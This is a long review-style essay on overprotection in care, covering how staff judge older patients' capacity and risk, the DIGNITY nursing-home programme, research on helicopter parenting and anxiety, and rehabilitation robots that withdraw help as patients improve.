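Usher and Stapleton (2022), in *Assessing Older Adults' Decision-Making Capacity for Independent Living*, held eight focus groups with 52 Irish occupational therapists, who help people manage everyday tasks and often advise on whether an old person can go home from hospital. By law, staff should presume that the person can make the decision. But the therapists said that staff tended to question a patient's capacity when the patient disagreed with them or with the family, and that patients who accepted a nursing home usually went there without an assessment.

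When disagreement counts as a symptom, a patient cannot object without casting doubt on her own judgement. Treating agreement as a sign of good judgement is also careless, since a confused person may agree to a move that she does not understand.

The therapists said that colleagues often treated capacity as something a person either had or lacked, and took a poor score on a memory test as proof that it was gone. Some colleagues confused capacity with competence. One therapist pointed out that a person who cannot manage her own tablets may still be able to choose who helps her with them. *Care for older adults with disabilities in Long Term Care Facility*, a study based on 14 interviews with care staff, found that staff tended to make a related mistake, linking physical dependence with mental decline. This could lead them to make decisions for a lucid woman because she uses a wheelchair.

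The therapists also said that their teams counted physical risks and overlooked psychological ones. A hospital can score somebody's risk of falling but, as one therapist put it, "We don't have any equation for psychological risk". A report on whether a man can go home might therefore list the stairs, the gas cooker and his last two falls, but leave out what he would lose by never living in his own house again.

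Staff worried that relatives would sue them, and they also needed relatives' help to send some patients home. If a daughter would not fill the gaps between paid carers' visits, her mother could not go home, however clearly she had asked to. Some therapists had heard colleagues or relatives, who knew that a move to a nursing home was permanent, tell the patient it was only for a few days.

### A walk that the carer forbids

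Fear of blame can lead to overprotection even if a carer is kind and knows the risks exactly. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that a walk in the garden is worth 10 to a resident, and carries a 2 percent chance of an injury that would cost her 200. The expected cost of the injury is

0.02 × 200 = 4.

Since 10 is more than 4, it is right to let her go.

Her carer faces a different calculation. If the walk goes well, the resident comes back happier, but the manager does not hear of it, and the carer feels perhaps a tenth of the benefit. If the resident breaks her hip, the carer has to ring the family and explain herself at a meeting, and she feels half of the harm. She therefore compares

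0.1 × 10 = 1 with 0.5 × 4 = 2,

and forbids the walk.

The walk is worthwhile for the resident if the chance of injury is below 5 percent, but the carer will forbid it if the chance is above 1 percent. If the risk is between the two, the resident loses a walk that would have been good for her on balance.

A home could remedy this by blaming carers less, but it could go too far. If the carer felt only a twentieth of the harm and still a tenth of the benefit, she would allow the walk at any risk up to 10 percent, which is twice what is good for the resident. Her decisions match the resident's interests at every level of risk only if she feels the same share of the harm as of the benefit. A manager could move her closer to that by asking at the end of each week who had been outside, as well as who had fallen. The home could also send a companion. If that cut the risk to below 1 percent, the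 carer would allow the walk even with unchanged incentives, but a resident who wanted to be alone would get less than the full benefit of 10.

Suppose another carer feels the full benefit and harm, but believes the chance of injury is 6 percent. She weighs a benefit of 10 against an expected harm of 12 and forbids the walk too. A third carer knows the risk but assumes that a woman of 84 can't care much about a garden. She values the walk at 3, weighs that against an expected harm of 4, and also forbids it. An observer using Baltes's codes would see no difference between the three carers, but a promise not to blame anyone would help only with the first. Accurate injury figures would help with the second, and the third would need to ask the resident how much the walk matters to her.

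The example puts pleasure and injury on one scale, which is hard to do in practice. It also doesn't specify who chooses the numbers. If the resident has decision-making capacity, she should choose the values that the example sets at 10 and 200.

### Incentives, beliefs and missing services

Several of the reasons staff give are incentives, such as fear of lawsuits, a manager's disapproval or an inspector's penalty. Medicare's 2008 payment rule gave whole hospitals a similar incentive. Saving time is another incentive. A carer who waits while a man does up his own buttons loses ten minutes that morning, while he gets the benefit over months. *Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence* reports on teaching staff to break tasks into steps for people with dementia, and warns that staff may not have time to use what they learn.

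Ageism, paternalism and the confusions about capacity are mainly matters of belief. An experiment that Lukas describes suggests that such beliefs can affect people who have nothing to lose. In 1998, Mary Lee Hummert and colleagues asked volunteers to imagine persuading an older person about a decision, and recorded what they said. When the volunteers pictured a cheerful, active person, 30 percent of their messages were patronising if the person was at home and 47 percent if the person was in hospital. For a despondent person, the figures were 42 and 53 percent. The volunteers could not be sued or disciplined, so the hospital setting itself seems to have made them more condescending. However, they were talking to imaginary people, and a patronising tone is much less serious than locking someone in.

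Old people may find it hard to correct such beliefs. In another study that Lukas cites, Ellen Ryan and colleagues found that when an older person firmly rejected patronising talk, people could see them as rude and take the rudeness as a further sign of poor communication skills. A humorous reply worked better. The Irish patients who objected to a nursing home had a similar problem, with much more at stake.

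Some causes of overprotection involve both carers' beliefs and their incentives. A team that never records psychological harm will not blame anybody for it, and new staff may also come to believe that it doesn't matter. The term "safety culture" covers both what people think is right and what their managers reward, so it does not identify what a hospital should change.

In other cases, the carers may be right about the danger. One Irish therapist complained that the health service could not offer a patient 7 hours of care a week at home, but could offer 168 hours in a nursing home. Going home may be too dangerous for a woman who would be alone all day with nobody to help her off the toilet. The staff who advise against it need not be prejudiced or afraid. A few hours of home care would change their advice more than training or legal protection would.

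### How far to trust the reasons

Interviews can show that staff fear lawsuits, but not that lawsuits are common or that this fear explains what staff do. A nurse may keep a patient in bed because the ward has always done so, and think of liability only when a researcher asks her for a reason. Fear of liability is also a respectable motive to report, because it makes the speaker sound prudent and puts the fault elsewhere, whereas people seldom report their own ageism. In the Irish focus groups, therapists attributed many of the failings to other people, including doctors, managers and relatives, and tended to describe their own profession as the one that defended the patient's wishes. They may be right, but Usher and Stapleton did not hear from the doctors, the relatives or the patients, and they recommend that future research should.

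The way researchers ask can also shape the answers. *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants* lists the questions for its interviews in Hunan Province, China. The researchers first asked assistants whether they encouraged old people to do the things they could still do, then what good it might do them, and only later whether the assistants supported the approach. Few employees would say no at that point. The researchers also asked about risks and difficulties, with examples, and those answers are probably more reliable because they do not make the speaker look good.

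Daily practice in the Pennsylvania homes was far from their official goal of independence, yet a survey of their staff might well have found strong support for that goal. But observation alone would not have shown whether the staff were hurried, frightened or simply used to helping. A better test would give carers the same written case and vary one detail at random. Half could read that the family had threatened to sue, and half that the family had promised not to. If both groups gave the same advice, fear of being sued would probably not be the main cause of overprotection. This test would show only what carers say they would do, so researchers would still have to watch some of them at work.

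### The DIGNITY programme

Researchers at Penn State and elsewhere have tried to base a training programme on the staff's reasons for caution. DIGNITY (Decision-making In aGing and demeNtIa for autonomy) is for nursing home staff who think a resident's wishes are risky. Its standard example is a resident with dementia who wants to go outside alone. *Community-engaged intervention mapping for developing the DIGNITY program* (Behrens, Van Haitsma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programme was built.

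They started from an older care-planning process with four steps. Staff first find out exactly what the resident wants. A man who asks to go out may want fresh air, or he may want to leave the building without an escort for once. Staff then discuss the choice and the alternatives with him and his family. Next they decide how to honour it, perhaps by agreeing on a route and a time of day. Finally they check how the plan is working and revise it. Two small descriptive studies had found the process useful, but it included no way to assess the risk or how taking it would affect the resident's quality of life.

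DIGNITY adds a worksheet on risks and their impacts, an assessment of decision-making capacity, and written records of what everyone discussed. Staff get a manual and a 60-minute in-person training session, followed by six one-hour online coaching sessions. The coaching is meant to give rural homes access to experts they could not otherwise consult.

Madrigal, Roman Jones and colleagues (2025), in *DIGNITY*, apply the programme to a harder case, in which a resident with dementia wants to share a bed with another resident with dementia. Staff explore what the resident wants and values, and whether the resident can understand the choice, appreciate what it means and reason about it. They then plan how to reduce any danger. The other resident could also be harmed, so a home would need to ask the same questions about both.

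Behrens and colleagues revised DIGNITY with advice from 53 people, including staff, inspectors, relatives and residents with dementia. The draft manual took an average of 66 minutes to read, longer than the training session, and many readers thought it was too much for care assistants. An ombudsman, who advocates for residents, warned that if nobody was primarily responsible for a task, people would assume somebody else was doing it. The team shortened the manual and made it clearer who should do what.

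The programme addresses both the beliefs and the incentives of staff. The training is supposed to make staff notice what a resident loses when they refuse a request, and a written record of a careful decision may protect staff if the resident is later hurt. The programme cannot give a home more staff, and an inspector who punishes every injury could undo much of the coaching's effect.

Nobody yet knows whether DIGNITY helps residents. Behrens and Boltz (2025), in *Balancing Autonomy and Safety*, describe a randomised pilot in four rural nursing homes to test whether the programme is acceptable and feasible. They also planned to report preliminary signs of efficacy, but four homes are too few for that, as were the two floors in Langer and Rodin's plant experiment. Behrens and colleagues suggest measuring whether staff intend to honour residents' risky preferences. A change in intention would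 be encouraging, but residents benefit only if staff act on it.

Nova Scotia's workshops on the dignity of risk have the same limitation. Murray, Gillis and colleagues (2025), in *Dignity of Risk Education With Healthcare Staff*, report that staff felt more confident about applying the principle afterwards. Only about 30 percent of participants returned the survey, and those who had enjoyed the workshop were probably more likely to. Murray and colleagues concluded that managers would have to support the change before patients could benefit. The Dutch home care trial is a reason for caution, because clients remained just as sedentary after staff were trained. To find out whether DIGNITY does any better, researchers would need to study many more homes and count how often residents got outside as well as how often they fell.

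## Surveys, long-term studies and experiments on overparenting

Perske's claim that people need some risk to grow should be easiest to test on children. A nurse may look after a patient for only a week, but parents look after a child for many years and are supposed to do less of it each year. Parenting is also relevant to AI because Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed that future AI should care about people as a mother cares about her baby.

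Overparenting, also called helicopter parenting, is parental help or control that exceeds what the child's age and ability require. In *Helikopter Ebeveynlik ile Genel Öz-Yeterlik Arasındaki İlişkinin Sistematik Gözden Geçirilmesi ve Meta-Analizi*, Asıcı (2026) traces the helicopter image to a 1969 book by Haim Ginott, in which a teenager complains that his mother watches him like a helicopter. Foster Cline and Jim Fay popularized the term in 1990.

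Whether an act counts as overparenting can depend on the child's age, so no list of behaviours can define it. Holding a child's hand beside a busy road is ordinary care at three but excessive at thirteen. Most of the research is about university students, who are easy for psychologists to recruit and whose parents have usually had time to become less involved.

### What the questionnaires ask

In a typical survey, students rate how much they agree with statements about their parents. A 2014 scale by Holly Schiffrin and colleagues includes the statements that the student's mother would call a professor about a grade the student thought unfair, and that she would try to intervene in a dispute with a roommate. On Terri LeMoyne and Tom Buchanan's 2011 scale, students rate whether their parents supervised their every move during childhood and often stepped in to solve problems.

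A parent can be both loving and overprotective. The Parental Bonding Instrument, a 1979 questionnaire, scores care and overprotection separately. Its users call high scores on both "affectionate constraint", and high overprotection with low care "affectionless control".

Ordinary involvement differs from overparenting mainly in who solves the problem. Suppose a student rings home after failing an exam. An involved father might ask what went wrong and help her think about what to do next, while an overparenting father would write to the examiner. *Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring’s Mental Health* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes normal involvement as guidance that suits the child's age and supports independence.

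Researchers have not always separated control from support when measuring overparenting. Ryan, Zimmer-Gembeck and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Correlates of Demanding and Responsive Features in Helicopter and Overprotective Parenting*, analysed two common questionnaires and separated demanding features from responsive ones. In parenting research, "demanding" usually refers to control and discipline, and "responsive" to attention and support. If a total score combines the two and correlates with anxiety, researchers can't tell from that score which one accounts for the link.

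### How strong the link is

Hu and colleagues pooled 44 studies with 21,607 participants. *Overparenting and offspring depression, anxiety, and internalizing symptoms* (Zhang and Ji, 2023) had already pooled 52 articles. Asıcı pooled 13 studies of self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can cope with new or difficult situations.

| Outcome | Source | Correlation with overparenting | Variation shared |
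|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Hu and colleagues | 0.20 | 4.0% |
| Depression | Zhang and Ji | 0.15 | 2.3% |
| Anxiety | Hu and colleagues | 0.16 | 2.6% |
| Anxiety | Zhang and Ji | 0.14 | 2.0% |
| Life satisfaction | Hu and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.8% |
| General self-efficacy | Asıcı | −0.15 | 2.3% |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation that two measures have in common. For depression, Hu and colleagues' figure gives

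0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

Only 4 percent of the variation in depression scores is associated with differences in overparenting. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 56 percent of students with above-average overparenting also have above-average depression scores, compared with 44 percent of other students. A counsellor who knew only that a student's mother rang every day could not predict much about the student.

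Imperfect questionnaires make a correlation look smaller than it is. If 20 percent of the variation in each scale were noise, a measured correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.25, which is still small.

The positive figure for life satisfaction means that students with more overprotective parents were very slightly more satisfied with their lives. For subjective wellbeing, Hu and colleagues report 0.09 in their abstract and −0.01 in their results, but only three studies measured it, so neither figure is strong evidence.

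*Parenting in Overdrive* (McCoy, Dimler and Rodrigues, 2024) pooled 53 studies of people in their late teens and twenties and found that overparenting was associated with poorer academic adjustment, lower self-efficacy and weaker self-regulation (the ability to manage one's own feelings and behaviour). Howard et al. (2020), however, compared 460 first-year students who had different combinations of helicopter parenting, supportive parenting and academic motivation, and found helicopter parenting unrelated to success and wellbeing at the end of the first semester.

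Researchers often describe these links in causal language. Shin and Adame (2024) write that a robust body of research has demonstrated "the negative impacts of helicopter parenting", and list associations with resilience, self-control and life satisfaction, among others. *When parental care hurts*, an article on the evolution of overparenting, calls the findings "somewhat mixed" but adds school burnout, internet addiction and misuse of pain medication to the list. If most of these associations come from the same kind of survey, one flaw could affect them all, so a longer list adds little to the case for harm.

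### Whether parents cause the anxiety

Vigdal and Brønnick (2022), in *A Systematic Review of "Helicopter Parenting" and Its Relationship With Anxiety*, looked for evidence that overparenting comes before anxiety or depression. Most of the 38 studies they reviewed found a link. But 33 of the 38 had questioned people only once, and none of the five that followed people over time was good enough to establish which came first.

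Those five studies disagreed. One followed 100 American boys and found that mothers' control predicted later depression but not anxiety. Another, of 376 families in Italy, Colombia and the United States, found that more control predicted less depression. Vigdal and Brønnick counted a study of 500 families, which followed children from 12 to 19, among the strongest. The minority who reported consistently high control also reported much more anxiety and slightly more depression. But that study measured psychological control, which includes making a child feel guilty or withdrawing affection. This is quite different from doing a child's tasks for him, such as filling in his job applications.

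This confusion affects the whole review, because only 14 of the 38 studies measured helicopter parenting itself, and most of the others measured parental control more generally. Helicopter parenting was directly linked to anxiety in 5 of the 10 studies that tested for a direct link, while parental control was in 11 of 12. Some of the 10 helicopter parenting studies may have been too small to detect a weak link, but the pattern suggests that parental control may be linked to anxiety more consistently than excessive help is.

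Vigdal and Brønnick conclude that the evidence is insufficient, but they also call helicopter parenting a modifiable risk factor. That label goes too far, because changing a parent's behaviour will help only if the behaviour causes the problem.

A child's anxiety may make parents more controlling. A mother whose son panics about phone calls, for example, will probably make more of them for him. Jennifer Hudson and colleagues tested this in 2009 by asking mothers to help other people's children prepare a speech. The mothers became more involved with clinically anxious children than with the others, even though they could not have caused the children's anxiety.

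Families also share genes, so an anxious mother may both overprotect her children and pass on a tendency to worry. Thalia Eley and colleagues watched mothers and their eight-year-old twins draw together on an Etch A Sketch. Mothers treated identical twins more alike than non-identical twins, which suggests that children's inherited traits affect how much their mothers control them. Genes also explained most of the link between mothers' control and children's anxiety. Eley's group later compared the families of adult twins, however, and found that anxiety seemed to pass from parents to teenagers more through family life than through genes. But they studied parents' anxiety, which can affect a child in many ways besides overprotection.

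The same person also usually reports both the parenting and the child's symptoms. In 31 of Vigdal and Brønnick's 38 studies, only the child reported on the parenting. A student who feels low may remember her parents as more intrusive than a cheerful sister would. In one of the studies, Chris Segrin and colleagues surveyed 653 pairs of parents and adult children and found no direct link between helicopter parenting and anxiety.

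None of these explanations needs to involve a strong influence. Suppose that a family tendency to worry has a correlation of 0.4 with overparenting and 0.4 with the child's anxiety. By itself it would produce a correlation between overparenting and anxiety of

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16,

which is Hu and colleagues' entire figure.

### Following families over time

Nicole Perry and colleagues avoided some of these problems in a 2018 study that started when the children were two. They watched mothers play with their toddlers and rated how controlling the mothers were, for example whether a mother kept telling her child which toy to use and how. They assessed the children again at five and ten. The study included 422 children, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Could Your ‘Helicopter Parenting’ Actually Be Detrimental to Your Child’s Development?*.

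The Swaddle's *Helicopter Parenting May Inhibit Skill Crucial to School Success* describes a study in which children whose mothers were more controlling at age two were worse at managing their emotions and behaviour at five. Children who managed their emotions better at five tended to have fewer emotional problems, better social skills and more productive schoolwork at ten.

Trained observers rated the mothers, and teachers provided some of the later reports, so gloomy children rating everything badly could not have produced the entire pattern. The order of events is also clearer than in a student survey. But two-year-olds already differ in temperament, and a mother will give more instructions to a child who throws toys than to one who stacks them. Shared genes could also explain part of the link between a mother's difficulty holding back and her child's. Perry's team made a good case that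 early control might matter, but they did not isolate its effect.

Most surveys of overparenting show only that students with more controlling parents are, on average, more depressed than other students. It would help to follow each family over time and see whether the student's depression changes when the parenting does. Suppose that Anna's mother rings ten times a week and Anna scores 20 on a depression scale, while Ben's mother rings twice and he scores 10, which fits the usual correlation. If Anna's mother then cuts her calls to five a week for a term and Anna still scores 20, the calls were probably not the problem. If Anna's score falls to 15 whenever her mother rings less, and rises again when the calls increase, the calls might be the problem.

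This comparison removes whatever stays the same within a family, including genes and most of personality. It does not show which is the cause and which the effect, because Anna's mother may ring more often when Anna sounds miserable. Researchers therefore need frequent measurements to see which changes first. Ellen Hamaker and colleagues showed in 2015 that the usual statistical model for repeated surveys confuses changes within people and lasting differences between them, so surveying the same students three times is not enough unless the analysis separates the two.

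*The longitudinal relationship between helicopter parenting and depressive symptoms among university students* (2026) reports on 491 students who answered three surveys. Students with more helicopter parenting exercised less, thought less of their physical abilities and had more depressive symptoms. The results fit a sequence in which overparenting discourages exercise, which lowers physical self-esteem and then mood. They could also fit a simpler explanation, that students prone to depression exercise less and worry their parents more. The authors recommend testing whether less helicopter parenting and more exercise would relieve the symptoms. Such a test would be more informative than another survey.

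### When an adult takes over

In 2021, Julia Leonard and colleagues randomly chose which children would get too much help, after first observing 34 parents and children working on a difficult puzzle. The more often parents took over the puzzle, the less persistent they said their children were, but these parents may only have learned to step in before the child gave up.

Leonard and colleagues then ran experiments with 150 children aged four and five. An adult took over a hard puzzle from one group of children and finished it. The adult either taught the other children how to work on the puzzle or left them to it. On the next task, the first group gave up sooner than the others. They still gave up sooner when the adult presented the takeover in a less discouraging way.

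The result is close to Avorn and Langer's in nursing homes, where helped residents did worse at a jigsaw than residents who had no practice. It also goes a little further, because the help affected a different task from the one the adult had taken over. But Leonard and colleagues measured how long children tried, not how much they could do, and giving up early on a task that is too hard can be sensible. The effect also appeared within minutes of a stranger's intervention, so the experiment doesn't show what years of a parent's help would do. A child whose father always ties her shoes might become much less persistent, or she might learn only that he is good at tying them.

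Children in the teaching group had help and persisted anyway, so what discouraged the others was probably having someone take over the task. Children often need less rescue than adults expect. *Natural Variability in Parent-Child Puzzle Play at Home* reports 250 occasions when a child failed to fit a piece and tried again, and the child eventually succeeded in 66 percent of them. Parents were playing too and may have helped, so the children might have succeeded less often alone.

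Experiments on anxiety have been smaller. In 2008, de Wilde and Rapee asked mothers to help 26 children prepare a speech, and told half the mothers to take control. The children then prepared another speech alone, and those whose mothers had taken control were more anxious when they gave it. With so few children, the study is only weak evidence that parents' control can cause anxiety as well as result from it.

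Stronger evidence comes from a trial of treatments for childhood anxiety. Parents of anxious children often accommodate the anxiety, for instance by answering for a child who is afraid to speak. Eli Lebowitz and colleagues randomly assigned 124 anxious children to cognitive behavioural therapy or to a programme in which therapists saw only the parents and taught them to give up these accommodations while showing confidence in the child. In 2020 the researchers reported that children whose parents took the programme improved about as much as those who had therapy themselves. No group went untreated, so some children might have got better anyway. The parents also learned to be more supportive while they withdrew their help, so the trial does not suggest that a frightened child benefits from being left alone.

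Ordinary parents may need little prompting to hold back. In 2024, Reut Shachnai, Leonard and colleagues asked parents to have their four- or five-year-olds get dressed. Parents who were first told that dressing was a chance to learn took over about half as much as those who weren't. But these parents had time to wait and children who could mostly dress themselves. If they had been rushing to catch a school bus, they might well have taken over anyway.

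### Lost independence and risky play

Peter Gray, David Lancy and David Bjorklund made a much larger claim in the *Journal of Pediatrics* in 2023, arguing that children's declining freedom to play and get around without adults has been a major cause of their worsening mental health over several decades. In their view, independent activity is enjoyable in itself and builds later confidence by teaching children that they can solve problems and influence what happens to them.

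Children's loss of freedom is well documented in some countries. Mayer Hillman and colleagues found that the share of English seven- and eight-year-olds who went to school without an adult fell from 80 percent in 1971 to 9 percent in 1990. Child deaths on the roads also fell over this period, although traffic grew a great deal. Hillman and colleagues argued that deaths fell because children had stopped using the roads, not because the roads had become safer for them. A hospital ward that prevents falls by keeping patients in bed likewise reduces accidents by restricting what people do.

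The claim about mental health is harder to establish, since many other things changed in those decades. Schools set more tests, families got smaller, and doctors became more willing to diagnose anxiety. Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt blame smartphones and social media for most of the deterioration since about 2012, although Haidt also thinks the loss of free play did harm.

The timing of changes in teenage suicide is a particular difficulty for Gray and his colleagues' theory. Among Americans aged 15 to 19, the suicide rate fell from about 11 per 100,000 in 1990 to below 7 in 2007, then rose to almost 12 by 2017. The rate fell in the 1990s even though children did not regain their freedom to roam. Gray has suggested that computers gave them a new place to play away from adults. He may be right, but if screen time counts as independence in one decade and not in the next, the theory is hard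 to test.

*Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* compares 70 countries over three decades. Worldwide, changes in anxiety disorders were not associated with changes in how much adults valued independence in children relative to close ties and obligations to others. In rich Western countries, a greater emphasis on independence tended to accompany more anxiety. This need not contradict Gray, because adults can value independence without permitting it. For example, a father may say in a survey that children should be self-reliant and still drive his daughter to school.

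More direct evidence comes from research on risky play, which includes climbing high, going fast, play-fighting and exploring out of adults' sight. Mariana Brussoni and colleagues reviewed 21 papers in 2015 and found that risky outdoor play was associated with more physical activity and better social health, though much of the evidence was weak. Helen Dodd and colleagues surveyed British parents of more than 1,900 children aged 5 to 11 and found that children who played more adventurously had slightly fewer emotional problems. But timid children probably play less adventurously, so the play may not have caused the difference.

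In a New Zealand trial that avoided this objection, Victoria Farmer and colleagues randomly chose eight of 16 schools to relax their playground rules, allow rougher play and put out loose objects such as tyres. Two years later, children at these schools were more likely than those at the other eight to say that they were happy at school and that other children pushed or shoved them, but less likely to tell a teacher about the pushing. The researchers could interpret this as either resilience or reluctance to complain. Happiness at school is also a poor measure of clinical anxiety, so the trial supports at most a modest version of Gray's argument.

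Camilo Ortiz and Matthew Fastman tried treating anxious children by asking them to do things without their parents, such as shopping or taking a bus. The children's anxiety fell, but the study included only four of them. No one has run a randomized trial of giving children more independence over a decade.

### Culture and dangerous neighbourhoods

Whether students see a parent's involvement as interference or affection may depend on their culture. Hu and colleagues found that overparenting correlated positively with life satisfaction in non-Western samples (a correlation of 0.15), while in Western samples the link was absent or negative. They suggest that where families value mutual dependence, children see a closely involved parent as caring. Asıcı likewise found that overparenting was more strongly linked to low self-efficacy in individualistic cultures.

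Culture seems to matter much less for anxiety and depression. Hu and colleagues found no significant cultural difference in how strongly overparenting is linked to either one, and Zhang and Ji also found the links largely the same across cultures. A student in Shanghai may therefore be grateful for her mother's attention and still be somewhat more anxious than her classmates. These comparisons are crude because Asıcı had only a handful of studies from outside the United States, and the "non-Western" category groups Turkey with Korea.

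The two larger reviews also differ on the effect of age. Hu and colleagues found a stronger link with anxiety among adults (0.18) than among adolescents (0.11), which would make sense if people resent control more as they grow up. Zhang and Ji found little difference by age. Both reviews offer little evidence about young children, the group Leonard and Perry studied.

Whether protection is excessive depends on the risk. In a 1996 study, Craig Mason and colleagues found that African American teenagers tended to behave worst when their mothers exercised either very little or very much control. The best amount of control was higher for teenagers whose friends were often in trouble. If a questionnaire covers only whether a mother supervises her son's every move, a mother who fears a bad grade would get the same score as one who has heard gunfire on her street.

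Keeping a child indoors may still be harmful in a dangerous area. *Neighborhood Social Processes and Adolescents' Depressive Symptoms* uses data from a study of Chicago families and reports that teenagers who felt more able to get around their neighbourhood later had fewer depressive symptoms. The paper describes this as consistent with Gray's argument. But teenagers on quiet streets have good reason to feel this way, which may partly explain the link. Telling a frightened girl to be more confident would not make her walk home safer, but an older cousin who walked with her for the first few weeks could teach her which streets to avoid.

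## Experiments and field studies of machines that help or watch over people

Rehabilitation robots support a patient's arm or leg during practice after a stroke or spinal injury, and their sensors record how much force they supply on every movement. A human helper often has to guess when someone can manage alone, but with these records researchers can measure how people respond to more help than they need. Engineers have also tried to build robots that help less as the patient improves.

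### Slacking

Patients tend to let the robot do the work. David Reinkensmeyer, an engineer at the University of California, Irvine, who has built such robots for decades, calls this slacking. In *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, Reinkensmeyer (2026) defines it as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when the error in a movement is small. The nervous system appears to trade accuracy against effort, so if a robot keeps the arm on course, the patient can relax and still see a good result.

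Secoli, Milot and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, measured slacking in 13 people with a left arm weakened by a stroke. The participants used their weak arm to follow a moving target on a screen while a robotic exoskeleton helped hold the arm up. They carried about half of the arm's weight and the robot carried the rest. When they did this while also clicking a mouse with the other hand whenever certain symbols appeared, their effort with the weak arm fell by about half. The robot supplied more force, but their tracking error still doubled.

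The researchers next added a beep that repeated faster as the arm strayed from the target. The participants' effort returned almost to its earlier level, and they did about as well on the clicking task as before. The robot's help was still available, but the participants could now hear the errors they had stopped noticing.

Healthy volunteers did not slack in this way when distracted, so the people who most need help may also be the most likely to rely on it too much. The comparison is rough, because the volunteers' average age was 27 and the stroke patients' was 56. *Selective control of gait subtasks in robotic gait training*, a study of a walking robot, found no reliance on the support among stroke survivors or healthy people. The stroke survivors saw feedback on each step, which may have kept them trying, and the healthy participants had only 50 steps of continuous support to get used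 to it.

### A robot that gradually helps less

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, worked out how a robot should withdraw its help. Engineers call this kind of control rule assist-as-needed. On each step, their robot tries to minimise

½ × (error in step height)² + ½ × λ × (robot's force)².

The first part penalizes the person's mistakes, and the second penalizes the robot's help. λ sets the balance between them. The robot suppresses almost every mistake and never stops helping if λ is very small, but allows big mistakes if λ is very large.

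The rule that follows from this is fairly simple. The robot keeps a fraction of the force it used on the last step and adds a correction for the last error. People seem to adjust their muscles in much the same way. Earlier experiments suggested that walkers keep about 76 percent of their extra muscle force from one step to the next unless an error calls for more. The robot's fraction is the person's fraction divided by 1 + λK², where K is the stiffness of the leg. With the values that Emken and colleagues used, this is

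0.76 / (1 + 0.1 × 3.0²) = 0.40.

The robot's help therefore fades faster than the person's effort does.

They tested the rule on ten healthy adults on a treadmill. To simulate an injury, a robot attached to the lower left leg pushed it upward during each forward swing, which made people step too high. Over tens of steps, the walkers learned to press down against the push. The researchers measured this learning by switching the push off without warning, since a walker who had learned to expect it would misstep.

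The robot then helped by cancelling part of the push. Errors were much smaller from the start, but the help never faded completely, because the robot treated the ordinary variation in people's steps as failure. When the researchers made it ignore errors within each walker's normal range, the help faded to zero for all ten walkers, and they learned about as much as they had without help.

Four of the walkers also tried a version of the robot that kept 90 percent of its force from one step to the next, a larger share than people keep of their own. It eventually cancelled 62, 88, 99 and 117 percent of the push. These four walked well while the robot helped but learned significantly less.

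This was a small experiment on healthy people who adapted within minutes. A safety harness would catch anyone who fell, so participants could make mistakes safely. Emken and colleagues point out that even well-designed help may slow learning. Where mistakes are neither dangerous nor discouraging, exaggerating them may teach people faster than reducing them.

### A simplified illustration

A version with invented numbers shows why the speed of withdrawal matters. Suppose that a task needs a total effort of d. The person supplies h and the robot supplies u, so the error is the effort still missing:

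e = d − h − u.

On each trial, both respond to the error and let some of their previous effort lapse:

new h = 0.9h + 0.2e

new u = fu + 0.2e

If f = 1, the robot keeps all of its help from one trial to the next. Any remaining error makes it help more, so its help stops growing only when the error is zero. When there is no error to correct, the person's effort shrinks by a tenth on each trial until none is left.

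If f = 0.8, the system settles when the error adds as much effort as lapses. For the person, 0.1h = 0.2e, so h = 2e. For the robot, 0.2u = 0.2e, so u = e. The whole task is then d = e + 2e + e = 4e, so the error is d/4.

| Robot's setting | Error | Person's effort | Robot's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | d/3 | 2d/3 | 0 |
| f = 0.8 | d/4 | d/2 | d/4 |
| f = 0.9 | d/5 | 2d/5 | 2d/5 |
| f = 1 | 0 | 0 | d |

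A manager who looked only at errors would choose f = 1. If d is 100 and the person and the robot both start from zero, the person's effort rises to about 36 by the sixth trial while the errors shrink, so the choice would seem right at first. The person's effort then falls to about 5 by the fiftieth trial. If the robot broke down at that point, the error would jump to about 95.

Even with f = 0.8, the person does less than they would alone. They return to 2d/3 only if the robot tolerates errors as large as d/3, the error they would make without it, and its help then fades to nothing. A machine that keeps correcting errors of that size will never stop helping.

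The assist-as-needed rule doesn't factor in what the person wants. In Baltes's example, an old woman chose to hand over her paperwork. An assist-as-needed controller would classify this as slacking and start giving the paperwork back to her.

### What trials found for patients

*Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery* (Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 randomised trials with 369 participants, most of whom had had a stroke. One trial compared assist-as-needed with constant guidance in 38 people whose strokes had happened at least six months earlier. After 18 sessions, the assist-as-needed group had improved by 4 points on a 66-point scale of arm impairment, and the constant-guidance group by 2. *Effects of Assist-As-Needed Upper Extremity Robotic Therapy after Incomplete Spinal Cord Injury* (Frullo, Elinger and colleagues, 2017) found no significant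 difference between the groups in a similar comparison with 14 patients.

Other trials suggest that more help can be better. In one trial of 13 stroke patients, those the robot assisted in every session gained 9.1 points, while those it assisted in half the sessions gained 5.8. Another trial gave 15 patients enough help to succeed 82 percent of the time and 15 others enough to succeed 55 percent. The two groups made similar gains, but the patients who got more help tended to be more motivated. Constant failure can also make people stop trying.

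Across nine trials, the groups that got robotic assistance, or the version of it that researchers expected to work better, did better by about 0.4 standard deviations. The confidence interval ran from roughly zero to 0.86, and Choudhuri and colleagues rated the certainty as low. Their review can't show whether slacking, or reduced effort, harms recovery, because they excluded trials in which one group had to try harder than the other. They excluded those trials to isolate the effect of the robot's physical help.

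Other studies provide evidence that patients' own effort matters. In *Robot-assisted reaching exercise promotes arm movement recovery in chronic hemiparetic stroke*, a randomised pilot, patients made the same number of reaching movements with or without mechanical help and improved about equally, which suggests that attempting the movements accounted for much of the improvement. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites an analysis in which patients who slacked more recovered less, though severe injuries could cause both the slacking and the poorer recovery. *Robot-Assisted Therapy in Upper Extremity Hemiparesis* reports that a machine that moved patients' limbs for them worked no better than a small amount of ordinary therapy.

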